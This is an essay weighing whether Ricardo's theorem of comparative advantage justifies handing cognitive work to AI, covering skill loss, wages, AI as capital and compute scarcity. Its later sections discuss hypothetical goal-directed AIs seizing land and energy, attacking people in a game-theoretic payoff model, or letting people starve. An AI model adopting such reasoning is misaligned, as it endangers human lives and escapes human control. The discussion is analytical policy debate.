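# Comparative advantage as a justification for handing cognitive work to AI

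## What the theorem of comparative advantage proves

Comparative advantage explains why two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Each party concentrates on what it does relatively best and trades for the rest. Economists worked out the principle in the early nineteenth century for trade between countries, and it applies in the same way to firms and individuals. In *David Ricardo’s Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, the trade theorist Roy Ruffin recalls that Paul Samuelson chose this principle when asked to name a law of economics that was both true and non-trivial.

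Some writers now apply the principle to artificial intelligence, which can draft, calculate, summarize and write software, often faster than people and sometimes better. They argue that people can do useful work alongside AI without being better than it at anything. People should hand over the cognitive tasks at which AI is relatively more productive and spend their own time on the others. A May 2026 Econlib essay gives similar advice and predicts that people will keep the work that calls for judgment, physical presence and improvisation. Whether the advice follows depends on what the theorem proves and assumes, which is easiest to see in the original example.

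### Cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), supposed that England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal therefore has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it gets more of either from the same amount of labour.

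Each of those quantities is called a lot here. In autarky, where each country produces everything it consumes, England spends 220 labour-years on one lot of each good and Portugal spends 170. If they trade one lot of English cloth for one lot of Portuguese wine, England can make two lots of cloth in 200 labour-years and Portugal can make two lots of wine in 160. Both countries end up with the same goods as before, but England saves 20 labour-years and Portugal saves 10.

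The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, which is what a producer must give up to make one more unit of something. The labour that makes one lot of cloth could instead make 100/120, or five-sixths, of a lot of wine in England, and 90/80, or nine-eighths, in Portugal. England therefore gives up less wine for each lot of cloth. Economists call this lower opportunity cost a comparative advantage, which England has in cloth and Portugal has in wine.

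Deardorff (1998), in *Benefits and Costs of Following Comparative Advantage*, stresses that the definition involves a double comparison, first between goods and then between countries. Nobody can therefore be at a comparative disadvantage in everything, because a country that gives up less wine than its neighbour for each lot of cloth must give up more cloth for each lot of wine. The only exception is when the ratios are identical, and then neither country has anything to gain from trade.

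The rate at which one party's product exchanges for the other's is the terms of trade. England will not accept less than five-sixths of a lot of wine for its cloth, since it could make that much itself, and Portugal will not pay more than nine-eighths. Ruffin gives the general form. Let a₁ and a₂ be the labour that a unit of each good takes at home, let a₁* and a₂* be the same for the foreign country, and let the home country have the lower relative cost in good 1. The price ratio must then satisfy

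a₁/a₂ ≤ p₁/p₂ ≤ a₁*/a₂*.

Outside that range, workers in both countries would all work in the same industry, and the shortage of the other good would bring its price back into the range. Strictly inside the range, each country produces only one good.

This textbook version differs from Ricardo's in assuming fixed abilities, a simplification that later economists added to make the arithmetic work. Ruffin reads Ricardo's four numbers as the labour contained in the quantities that the two countries actually exchange, with the terms of trade already settled. Morales Meoqui (2014), in *Reconciling Ricardo’s Comparative Advantage with Smith’s Productivity Theory*, accepts that reading and points out that Ricardo never assumed constant costs. Elsewhere in his book, Ricardo wrote that the labour needed to produce things changes daily.

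Ricardo did insist on another assumption, that labour and capital stay in their own country. If they could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if Portugal made both the wine and the cloth. He thought this didn't happen because owners feared for capital out of their sight and people were reluctant to leave home. By Ruffin's count, about half the words Ricardo spent on comparative advantage concern this immobility. Later theorists relaxed the assumption, and Ruffin reports that the basic insight still holds even in a model where capital moves freely and only labour stays put.

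Ricardo made the same point about individuals in a footnote. Two men can both make shoes and hats, but one is better by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Ricardo asks whether both would not benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other only hats. The arithmetic supports this. In the time the other man takes to make one hat or one pair of shoes, the better man makes 1.2 hats or 1.33 pairs, so he gives up only 0.9 of a hat for each pair of shoes he makes, while the other gives up a whole hat.

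### Analyses and meetings

The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI system. Suppose that a person can write 2 analyses or handle 4 client meetings in an hour, and that an AI system can write 20 analyses or handle 10 meetings with one unit of compute (the computing capacity it uses to run). The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks if an hour and a unit of compute are comparable inputs, though nothing below depends on that assumption. Compute, like the person's time, has an opportunity cost because it is scarce and a unit used for meetings cannot also be used for analyses.

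| | Analyses | Meetings | Cost of one analysis | Cost of one meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one hour | 2 | 4 | 2 meetings | 0.5 analyses |
| AI, one unit of compute | 20 | 10 | 0.5 meetings | 2 analyses |

For each meeting, the person gives up half an analysis and the AI gives up two, so the person has the comparative advantage in meetings and the AI has it in analyses. The person gains from selling meetings for more than half an analysis each, and the firm that runs the AI, if it has a use for meetings, gains from buying them for less than two. The terms of trade must therefore fall between 0.5 and 2 analyses per meeting.

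Without trade, a person who splits the hour evenly completes 1 analysis and 2 meetings. If one meeting trades for one analysis, the person can instead handle 4 meetings, keep 2 and exchange the other 2 for 2 analyses. That leaves 2 analyses and 2 meetings, a gain of one analysis from the same hour. The firm also gains, because it gives up only 2 analyses for the 2 meetings. Handling them itself would have used a fifth of its unit of compute, which could have produced 4 analyses.

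Both can gain because the pair produces more in total. If the person and the unit of compute both did only analyses, they would produce 22. Moving the person to meetings first sacrifices the fewest analyses, half of one per meeting, and gives 20 analyses and 4 meetings. It is worth diverting compute only for a fifth meeting, which means giving up 2 more analyses. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, draw the same kinked frontier for two imaginary countries, although they go on to attack how economists use it.

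The AI's overall productivity doesn't affect who should do what. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) illustrates this with two growers of carrots and bananas, one of whom becomes ten times as productive at both. That grower still gives up four carrots for each banana and should still grow carrots. Likewise, if a unit of compute could produce 200 analyses or 100 meetings, the AI would still give up 2 analyses for each meeting, and the range of acceptable terms of trade would not change.

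Ricardo saw that an improvement in making only one of the goods could stop the trade or even reverse it. His example was England discovering a better process for making wine. On his numbers, once English wine takes fewer than 100 labour-years, England will no longer give one lot of cloth for one lot of wine. At about 89, the ratio of labour for wine to labour for cloth is the same in both countries, so no rate of exchange benefits both, even though English wine still takes more labour than Portuguese wine.

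The gap between the ratios also limits the possible gain. In Ricardo's example, the opportunity cost of cloth in Portugal is 1.35 times that in England, and trade saves about 9 percent of England's labour and 6 percent of Portugal's. In the AI example, the gain is large only because the example assumes that opportunity costs differ by a factor of four. Deardorff admits that the gains economists measure from trade between countries are real but "depressingly small", although he suspects that the models miss some of them.

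### The exact result

If abilities are fixed, property is secure and exchange is voluntary, trade lets each party consume at least as much as it could alone. If the parties also have different opportunity costs, and each wants some of what the other makes at a lower opportunity cost, there are prices at which both consume more.

Let x be the number of analyses and y the number of meetings. Alone, the person in the example can have any mix for which x/2 + y/4 ≤ 1, because the work must fit into one hour. If the person can trade one meeting for one analysis, any mix for which x + y ≤ 4 is possible. Every mix that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, and a person who wants at least some analyses can now have more. In general, trade takes away none of a person's options, because anyone free to trade can decline and go on producing exactly as before.

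That reasoning shows why the conditions are needed. A party that can no longer produce alone has lost its alternative to trade, and a party that cannot refuse a trade may end up worse off than without it. On property, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011) observe in *Trade in the Shadow of Power* that trade theory since Ricardo has assumed perfectly defined rights that cost nothing to enforce, an assumption they call untenable between states. In their later model, from *Trade and Insecure Resources* (2013), states arm themselves over contested land, oil or water. At some world prices, free trade leads them to arm so heavily that the cost of security exceeds the gains from trade, and one or all of them would have been better off without trade.

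Another limit is that the theorem guarantees gains only in comparison with autarky, or no trade at all. In *The Gains from International Trade*, Samuelson (1939) argued that some trade is better than none, and that this does not depend on Ricardo's labour theory of value. He also held that nobody can show rigorously that free trade is better for a country than every other kind of trade. Applied to AI, the theorem compares a person who trades with AI to one who does without it altogether, and does not by itself rank the many arrangements in between.

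Both parties can gain over autarky and still earn different amounts. At a price of 1, the person's hour is worth 4 analyses and the unit of compute is worth 20. Depending on the price, the unit of compute earns between 2.5 and 10 times as much as the hour. These limits are the AI's productivity advantages in meetings (10 to 4) and in analyses (20 to 2). Ruffin shows that productivity advantages limit the ratio of wages between two trading countries in the same way.

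### Gains in total and gains for everyone

When a single person trades, the same person gives something up and gets something back. A country, a firm or a profession contains many people, and the theorem proves less about such groups. Deardorff writes that a country allowed to trade will gain in the sense that "the benefits of trade exceed the costs", but some of its members can still lose.

Suppose an office has three people. Two can do either task at the rates above, and the third can write 2 analyses an hour but cannot handle meetings. Before AI, an analysis exchanges for 2 meetings within the office, and each person ends the hour with 1 analysis and 2 meetings. Then AI analyses become available in exchange for one meeting each. The two versatile workers switch entirely to meetings and end up with 2 analyses and 2 meetings apiece. The specialist now gets only 1 meeting for an analysis,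 and ends up with 1 analysis and 1 meeting. If each versatile worker gave the specialist half an analysis, the specialist could trade it all for the lost meeting and the versatile workers would still be better off than before, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will do this.

Trade economists have long known about such losses. In 1941 Wolfgang Stolper and Samuelson proved, for a standard model with two inputs such as labour and capital, that opening to trade lowers the real income of whichever input is scarce in the country. Economists disagree about what follows from this. Nicholas Kaldor had argued in 1939 that an economist need only show that the winners could compensate the losers, and that whether they do so is a political question. Glick and Lozada reply that a policy that is good with compensation may not be good without it, just as driving away in a dealer's car is acceptable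 only if you pay for it. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the losers usually aren't compensated in practice. Deardorff defends liberal trade but agrees that some people lose even in the best case. He would offset their losses through social policy, and he leaves open whether existing policies do so. All of them accept the arithmetic, and their disagreement is about values and politics.

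For a whole economy, the proof needs further conditions. Deardorff lists competition in which nobody can influence prices, markets in which supply meets demand, no distorting taxes, and no externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the chooser that no price reflects. Where these conditions fail, the total gain is no longer certain. Deardorff still expects a gain in most cases, partly because a distortion is as likely to make trade more beneficial as less beneficial, and partly because a more direct remedy, such as a tax on pollution, will do better than restricting trade.

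Even when every condition holds, the theorem leaves several things out. It treats abilities as fixed, although practice and disuse change them. It sets a range for the terms of trade but not the price within it, so it doesn't determine how the parties divide the gain, as the Econlib essay acknowledges. It assumes the other party will keep supplying. It also counts only what people consume as a benefit, so an hour spent writing an analysis counts only as labor used up, even for someone who finds the work worth doing.

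## The argument for delegating cognitive work, premise by premise

People who recommend delegation, meaning giving a cognitive task to an AI system and using what it returns, often start from the limits on a person's time. In *Scarcity and the Machine* (Mises Wire, 2026), Michael Matulef points out that a person has only 24 hours in a day, however good AI becomes. He thinks people who refuse to use AI make the same mistake as people who hand it everything and complain about the flat results. Both ask who is better at the task, when they should ask what else the person could do with the hour. A professional who competes with AI at drafting and summarizing has less time to decide what is worth doing and how the parts fit together.

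Matulef doesn't claim to know which tasks these are for each person. When clients stop paying a premium for work that AI does as well and more cheaply, that is a sign to move to other work. When a firm builds an AI process that its staff avoid because it slows them down, the loss is a sign that the firm misjudged. Matulef opposes both rules that ban AI from certain tasks and rules that make everyone use it, because no authority can know in advance where each person's comparative advantage lies.

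Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues from the example of a weaver's household in Lancashire in the 1800s. The master weaver is better than the apprentice at every task, but the apprentice winds the bobbins because an hour the master spends winding is an hour away from the loom. The example doesn't quite work as written, because the master is twice as fast at everything. The two therefore have identical opportunity costs, and neither gains by specializing. The master needs a larger lead at the loom, such as being three times as fast at weaving and twice as fast at winding.

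With AI, the person is in the apprentice's position. The essayist expects people to remain useful because they are short of time, whereas AI systems are short of compute. The essayist cites Agarwal and colleagues (2024), who showed that algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists. A radiologist still talks to the patient, coordinates with other clinicians and judges whether an abnormality calls for treatment. An AI system could perhaps do some of that too, but the same compute could read thousands of other scans.

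The essayist concludes that people should give up the tasks where the machine is "a superior rival" and concentrate on judgment. That phrase describes absolute advantage, so if AI is better at everything, as in the example of analyses and meetings, the advice would be to give up everything. The advice follows from the theorem of comparative advantage only if it means giving up the tasks where AI's lead is largest.

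### Thinking that leads to more thinking

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, the blogger Andy Masley answers a different worry, that people who let a chatbot think for them will end up thinking less. In economics, the "lump of labour" fallacy is the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. In fact, a new car factory creates work for mechanics, who create work for toolmakers. Masley borrows "lump of cognition" from Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, to describe the same mistake about thought, since thinking about one thing usually gives people more to think about.

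Someone who watches a film leaves the story, music, lighting and sets to other people, and nobody calls that lazy. As a child, Masley saw *The Lord of the Rings* and thought about nothing else for days, because so many adults had put so much thought into it. He now uses chatbots as research assistants to do long searches for sources, which he reads and checks himself. Human research assistants don't make scholars stupid, and he sees no reason why chatbots should.

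This is an argument for specialization in general, and it doesn't depend on Ricardo's theorem. Buchanan and Yoon (2002), in *Globalization as Framed by the Two Logics of Trade*, separate two reasons why people gain from trade. In Adam Smith's account, people produce more when they concentrate on one thing, so even two identical people gain by dividing the work between them. In Ricardo's, the gain comes from existing differences between people, so identical people would gain nothing. Masley's film-makers fit Smith's account, since they had spent decades on stories, images and music.

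Masley therefore doesn't need to compare anyone's opportunity costs. But Smith's account raises a problem for delegating. As Buchanan and Yoon recall, Smith thought that a philosopher and a street porter might differ very little before they took up their trades. If ability comes largely from practice, people who give up a task will probably get worse at it or never become good at it. The textbook version of Ricardo's theorem avoids this problem only because it holds abilities fixed.

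Masley accepts part of this, and lists five kinds of thinking that people should do themselves. The first is thinking that builds complex tacit knowledge (hard to put into words) that they will need later. Letting a chatbot do your homework is like hiring someone to attend class in your place. People should also do their own thinking when it expresses care for someone else, when the experience is valuable in itself, and when faking it would be deceptive, as in messages on a dating app. The fifth kind is thinking about a problem that is extremely important to get right, if they don't fully trust the helper.

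### How much the exceptions cover

The Norwegian blogger Erik Johannes, in *Outsourcing thinking* (2026), largely agrees with Masley's list but thinks it covers far more of life than Masley supposes. As a piano student, Johannes tried to learn jazz improvisation by improvising, but kept playing much the same riffs. A tutor explained that good improvisers learn many existing tunes by heart, playing them over and over until they have an intuition for what sounds good. Johannes concludes that people build knowledge through repetitive work as well as deliberate study, and underestimate how much of it comes from boring tasks.

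Johannes's example from office life is harder for Masley to answer. In it, a chatbot does all the administration on a research project perfectly. The researcher has more time for research, but feels less ownership of the project and has less of the background needed for its larger decisions. Johannes agrees that there is no fixed pool of thinking to use up, but he sees another fallacy in the idea that it doesn't matter what people think about, as long as they think about something.

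He applies the exception for deception to most writing with a personal author, as well as to dating apps. The choice of words is part of what such writing means, and people develop their ideas by looking for words to express them. He exempts what he calls functional text, such as computer code, recipes and documentation.

Both writers argue from examples, and Johannes says his case rests partly on values that no study of efficiency could overturn. But part of the disagreement is factual. Masley thinks the hours people spend on drudgery, such as searching for sources and administering a project, are mostly wasted, while Johannes thinks this drudgery helps them get to know the work. Experiments on what people can still do without AI could help settle which tasks have this benefit. Even if Johannes is right that people always lose something when they automate, they may gain more than they lose.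 For example, a researcher who saves ten hours a week might reasonably accept a weaker grasp of the budget.

### Delegating and staying well paid

People who argue for delegation often make promises about pay too. Commenting on the Econlib essay, Jon Murphy wrote that people who find where AI complements them will become more productive "and thus gain a higher salary". Matulef tells workers who lose their old niche that a more valuable one is "almost always" available. But whether people should delegate is a separate question from whether they will keep well-paid work.

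Suppose a translator finishes 5 pages a day and charges $40 a page, earning $200. With AI drafts she can finish 20 pages, but so can every other translator, and competition pushes the price down to $8 a page. She now earns $160 a day with AI and would earn $40 without it. She is right to delegate, even though she is worse off than before AI arrived. The theorem compares what she can do with and without the option to trade, but does not account for how AI has changed the price of her work.

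The economist Daniel Susskind makes the same distinction in *What Will Remain for People to Do*. He argues that even if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people, people would still have tasks, because leaving them idle would be a waste. But he knows of no economic law that guarantees the wages would be enough to live on. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is more hopeful, provided that AI faces limits that people do not, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

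The Econlib essayist accepts that cheaper compute would pull wages down, but argues that its price cannot keep falling as fast as it has recently. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Today's chips have gates about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so the essayist concludes that density can improve only 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and density depends on area, so shrinking transistors that much in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. The essayist's other reasons, that data centres need land and electricity and that demand for compute grows as it gets cheaper, do not depend on this figure.

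How easily people can change occupation also matters. In Smith's account, as Buchanan and Yoon describe it, porters can become philosophers, so large differences in pay tend not to last. In Ricardo's account, the differences between people are natural, and those who sell the same thing as a newcomer may be permanently worse off. Matulef argues in Ricardo's terms, but his confidence that people will find another niche fits Smith's account better.

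### Seven premises

Leaving pay aside, the conclusion is that people should give AI the cognitive tasks for which it has the lower opportunity cost and spend their own time on the rest. Getting from the theorem to this conclusion takes seven premises.

1. The theorem holds in the case at hand. Where its conditions fail, so does the guarantee of a gain. The textbook version also ignores the trouble of arranging the exchange, and a two-line email that takes three lines to request is quicker to write yourself.

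2. Delegating to AI is trade in the theorem's sense. The theorem needs two parties, each of which gives up something to do a task. Susskind offers some support, since economists' current models of automation have the same mathematical form as Ricardian models of trade, with labour and machines in place of two countries. But a model running on a laptop that would otherwise sit idle gives up nothing, whichever task it does, so it has no opportunity costs to compare. Both Matulef and the Econlib essayist also call AI a tool, and nobody trades with a calculator.

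3. People's abilities don't depend on who does the work, or people count the loss when they choose. Otherwise a choice that is efficient today can leave them worse off later. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, grants that calculators have probably made people worse at mental arithmetic, a loss that many would knowingly accept. The weaver's apprentice could lose more. Winding bobbins may be the best use of each day, but an apprentice who does nothing else for seven years will not be a weaver at the end of them.

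4. The person can tell good output from bad. The theorem treats every unit of a good as equally sound, so a low cost per analysis means little if some of the analyses are wrong and nobody notices. A tenant who has AI draft a lease in a language she cannot read may sign a clause she would have refused. Masley meets this premise in his own research by reading the sources himself.

5. Supply continues on acceptable terms. The guarantee depends on being able to decline a trade. A shop that has let its only bookkeeper go no longer has that choice, at least for a while, and may have to pay if the AI provider triples its price.

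6. What matters is what people produce and consume. The theorem ignores how anyone made the goods. Johannes gives the case of a chatbot that sends a friend birthday greetings. The message arrives on time, but nobody has thought of the friend. Susskind's example is chess, which is more popular than ever although computers long ago overtook the best human players, because people care who is playing.

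7. People keep something worth trading. A comparative advantage is no use if nobody wants what it produces. Suppose that a clerk's only advantage over AI is in deciphering handwritten forms. When the office stops using paper, the clerk is still relatively better at reading handwriting, but has nothing to offer in exchange for the AI's work. This premise doesn't require good pay, only that people can put the hours they free to some use that others value.

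## AI as a trading partner or as capital

Ricardo's theorem is about trade between two parties, so it applies to delegating work to AI only if the AI is a trading partner. In his example, England trades with Portugal, whose people own their labour, have other uses for it and enjoy what they earn. Unlike Portugal, a machine is what economists call capital. Someone owns it, other people pay to use it, and manufacturers will build more if it earns more than it costs to build.

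Econlib's essay compares AI to a master weaver whose time is better spent on work other than winding bobbins. But unlike today's AI systems, the master keeps the money from the cloth. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it. The company owns all of the system's time and all the money it brings in.

There is still a trade when someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot, but it is with the company that runs it. The subscriber earned the $20 by doing other work, and the company uses compute that it could have sold to another customer. Each gives something up and each can decline, so the theorem can apply to the two of them. (How freely a subscriber can decline after years of relying on one supplier is another matter.)

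Suppose an insurer runs AI agents on rented servers to process claims. The insurer trades with the cloud company and with its own staff, but nobody trades with the agents. A claims handler bargains with the insurer, though she may feel that she and the AI have divided the work between them. This affects who gets the gain. A self-employed AI subscriber who saves an hour can decide what to do with it, while the handler's saved hour belongs to her employer unless her contract says otherwise.

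*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) builds this distinction into a theorem about when competitive markets are efficient. The theorem requires specifying, before any exchange begins, whose welfare counts and who is only a delegate acting for someone else. The delegate's aims must match those of the person it acts for, or prices must reflect the loss the mismatch causes that person. If a booking agent picks flights for the commission, the traveller bears the loss, and the agent's "gains" do not offset it.

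### A rule for assigning tasks

The economist Josh Hendrickson uses comparative advantage to argue that AI won't take every job. A person should do task j whenever

w/L(j) < c/A(j).

Here w is the hourly wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. L(j) is how much of the task a person completes in an hour, and A(j) is how much AI completes with a unit of compute. Each side of the inequality is therefore the cost of completing one unit of the task.

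In the earlier example, the person does 2 analyses or 4 meetings in an hour, and the AI does 20 analyses or 10 meetings with a unit of compute. Suppose the wage is $40 an hour and a unit of compute costs $200.

| | Cost of one analysis | Cost of one meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Person at $40 an hour | $20 | $10 |
| AI at $200 a unit | $10 | $20 |
| AI ten times as productive, still at $200 a unit | $1 | $2 |

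In the first two rows, the person is cheaper for meetings and the AI is cheaper for analyses, which is how the theorem would divide the work. Rearranging the condition shows that a person should do the task when L(j)/A(j) is greater than w/c. Here w/c is 0.2, which is between the L/A of 0.4 for meetings and 0.1 for analyses. The division depends only on the ranking of the tasks and the relative price of labour and compute.

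But this is a rule for getting work done at the lowest cost, and it works just as well without a trading partner. A labourer who earns $30 an hour digs one metre of trench an hour, or $30 a metre. An excavator that costs $150 an hour digs 20 metres an hour, or $7.50 a metre. Around a buried gas pipe, the excavator can dig only 2 metres an hour, which comes to $75 a metre, so the builder gives that stretch to the labourer. Using the excavator has an opportunity cost only because other builders would pay to hire it, and that money would go to its owner.

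In the last row of the table, AI has become ten times as productive at both tasks. At the old prices it is cheaper for both, so nobody would hire the person at $40. Hendrickson replies that the prices would change. Firms would want more compute and less labour, so wages would fall relative to the price of compute until people were again the cheaper choice for something. In this example, L/A for meetings is 0.04, so firms would hire the person for meetings only if the wage were less than 4 percent of the price of compute. That could mean a wage below $8 with compute still at $200, or a wage of $40 with compute above $1,000. Hendrickson accepts that people could keep a comparative advantage while their wages fall towards subsistence.

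A lower wage can harm people because they also need food and housing, which don't get cheaper just because analyses do, and a person who owns no land can't produce them instead. If people needed only analyses and meetings, a lower wage would do no harm. As long as it stayed high enough for AI to remain the cheaper source of analyses, an hour's pay would still buy at least the 2 analyses or 4 meetings that the person could produce alone.

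### Ricardo changes his mind

A country that dislikes the terms on offer can refuse to trade and be no worse off than before, but a worker has no such protection against other people's use of machines. If the translator whose rates collapsed refused to use AI, she still wouldn't get back the $200 a day she used to earn, because that income depended on what her competitors did.

Ricardo came to worry about this. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he wrote that his opinions had changed considerably, and that replacing human labour with machinery was often very harmful to labourers. He had long believed that labour-saving machinery benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people changed jobs. If stocking makers lost their work, he had reasoned, the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ people elsewhere.

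His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and uses the other £13,000 to pay the next year's wages. One year he puts half the men to work building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages.

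The capitalist still has £20,000 in all and makes the same profit, which will buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper. But he can now employ well under half as many people. The workers he dismisses never agreed to this and couldn't have prevented it by refusing to work with the machine. The food that would have paid them doesn't exist, because the men who would have produced it were building the machine. Ricardo concluded that labourers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

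He still didn't want the state to discourage machinery. He thought that in practice machines come in gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings, and that the further savings they make possible would eventually employ as many people as before. If a country held machinery back, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), replied that the harm in Ricardo's example comes entirely from the cost of building the machine. If the capitalist had built it out of his profits, or if it had produced much more, the fund for wages would have grown. Senior didn't believe there was any recorded case of inanimate machinery reducing a country's total output. Britain's yearly consumption of cotton wool, for instance, had risen from less than 100,000 pounds before the spinning jenny to 190 million.

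But Senior made an exception for machines that consume what labourers would otherwise have consumed. He was thinking of horses, which Ricardo had also discussed. Suppose that 20 farm workers produce enough food for themselves and for 6 others who serve the farmer. If five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten, the farmer gains by replacing eight of the men with horses. The food left for labourers then feeds 18 people instead of 26. Senior thought this was causing much of the distress in Ireland at the time, although he expected the change to be beneficial in the end.

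Economists who model AI today also disagree about who loses. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, find that AI raises average wages and narrows wage inequality, whether it progresses slowly or rapidly. In their model, AI simplifies many tasks, so less skilled workers can compete for jobs that used to be out of reach. Leukhina (2026), in *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, assumes instead that AI complements skilled workers, and reaches the conclusion in her title. Because both models are built on comparative advantage, their disagreement supports the complaint in the online essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* that people use a correct statement about production to predict how well most people will do.

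### Whether compute stays scarce

Noah Smith's argument for continued employment, which he published on Noahpinion in March 2024, depends on compute being scarce and doesn't require AI to be a trading partner either. Suppose that a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, and that a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but its owner would have to charge $2,000 for a $1,000 appointment to match what the compute could earn in engineering. Patients therefore see the human doctor, and the AI does engineering.

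Many readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith answered that more AI would make society richer, and that a richer society would find more uses for AI. He argued that using compute for one thing would therefore still mean giving up another, however much compute there was.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from the same month, the blogger Steve Newman asked why people wouldn't just build more. He imagined a ruler of the planet who cared only about material wealth, and asked why this ruler would feed and house inefficient human workers when the same resources could go into chip factories. Farmland could become a solar farm, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. Smith agreed that his argument needs a bottleneck that stops people from turning energy into compute at will. He suggested Rock's Law, the observation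 that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman pointed out that the world could still afford new factories, or at worst keep building the previous generation, and Smith agreed.

Under Hendrickson's condition, firms will hire a person for meetings only if the wage is less than 0.4 times the price of compute, given the original productivities. The wage must therefore be below $80 an hour when compute costs $200, and below $20 when it costs $50. Investors will keep building data centres as long as a unit of compute sells for more than the cost of the chips, energy and land that go into it, so in the long run the cost of these inputs limits the wage. If the construction also drives up the price of energy and land, data centres will resemble Senior's horses more than the spinning jenny, because workers will pay more for food and heating out of lower wages.

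Smith used horses to explain the danger in 2024. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived, but the city land for their stables and the human effort to care for them had more profitable uses. When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he added a preface stressing that he had only said well-paid work was possible. Such work depends on limits that apply to AI and not to people, either on compute itself or on the energy and land that data centres may use. He now describes the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not a hard cap.

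By the end of their emails, he and Newman agreed that people would have plenty of work if there were a natural limit on making more AI, or if governments imposed one. Without either, governments could share out the wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. If none of this happened and AI replaced every human skill, many people could become destitute. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit, and if he is right, human wages will depend more on politics than on comparative advantage. A legal limit would protect wages, but only by keeping AI expensive for everyone who uses it. Sharing ownership of AI avoids that problem, and is possible only because AI is capital. A worker who owns part of a data centre receives a share of what users pay for compute as well as a wage.

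### AI systems that trade for themselves

A future AI might have goals of its own and want things that people could provide. Sceptics say that it still wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) answers in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so for perhaps $5 worth of sugar they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People don't trade with ants because there is no way to tell ants what to do or what they would get in return. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants doesn't apply to them.

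Grace also rejects the idea that the stronger party could take what it wants, since nobody can seize a clean pipe from an ant colony. But an AI could seize land and energy without anyone's cooperation, and people have often forced other people to work. The LessWrong post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's result assumes traders who own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Horses never had that choice, so what happened to them doesn't contradict the result. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, having the Portuguese make the wine would still be efficient, but the dictator would decide whether they got anything for it.

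Trade with such an AI would therefore need enforced property rights on both sides. Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think that otherwise people and AIs would each have reason to strike first. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points and ends the game, while each round of trade gives both sides 3 points. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more than the attack. They leave out discounting, which gives future gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only about 3,000 points, less than the attack. Trade is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06 percent a round, which is plausible if rounds are very short.

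The AI must also have a reason to hire people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might offer people something in exchange for maintaining its servers, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, and keep its compute for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people use energy it needs, and it would do better to take the world's power supply and let them starve. Noah Smith's condition applies here too, but in this case no government can be sure of imposing a limit.

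Making AI a real trading partner would also cost people income. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own the compute they run on and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The income from that compute would go to the AIs. Smith lists this among his worries, because his argument assumes that people own AI and receive its profits.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks people could live on their property even if AIs had no use for their labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, but they don't, partly because each state would then wonder whether it was next. He expects AIs to leave human property alone for the same reason. He wouldn't give property rights to current models, though, because he thinks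 an AI should first have lasting desires. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could agree to dispossess only those who produce nothing useful. Assadi replied that no AI would want that rule, because newer models will eventually make every AI obsolete. His answer is weaker if owners can keep upgrading old AIs, as Filan suspects they can, because an AI that expects to stay useful has less to fear from such a rule.

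## Learning lost by specializing according to present ability

People who hand a task to AI stop practising it, whether AI is a trading partner or a machine. The third premise of the argument for delegation was that people's abilities don't depend on who does the work, or that people account for any loss of ability when they choose what to delegate. If abilities do depend on practice, the current division of work helps determine who will be relatively better at each task later. Economists call this dynamic comparative advantage.

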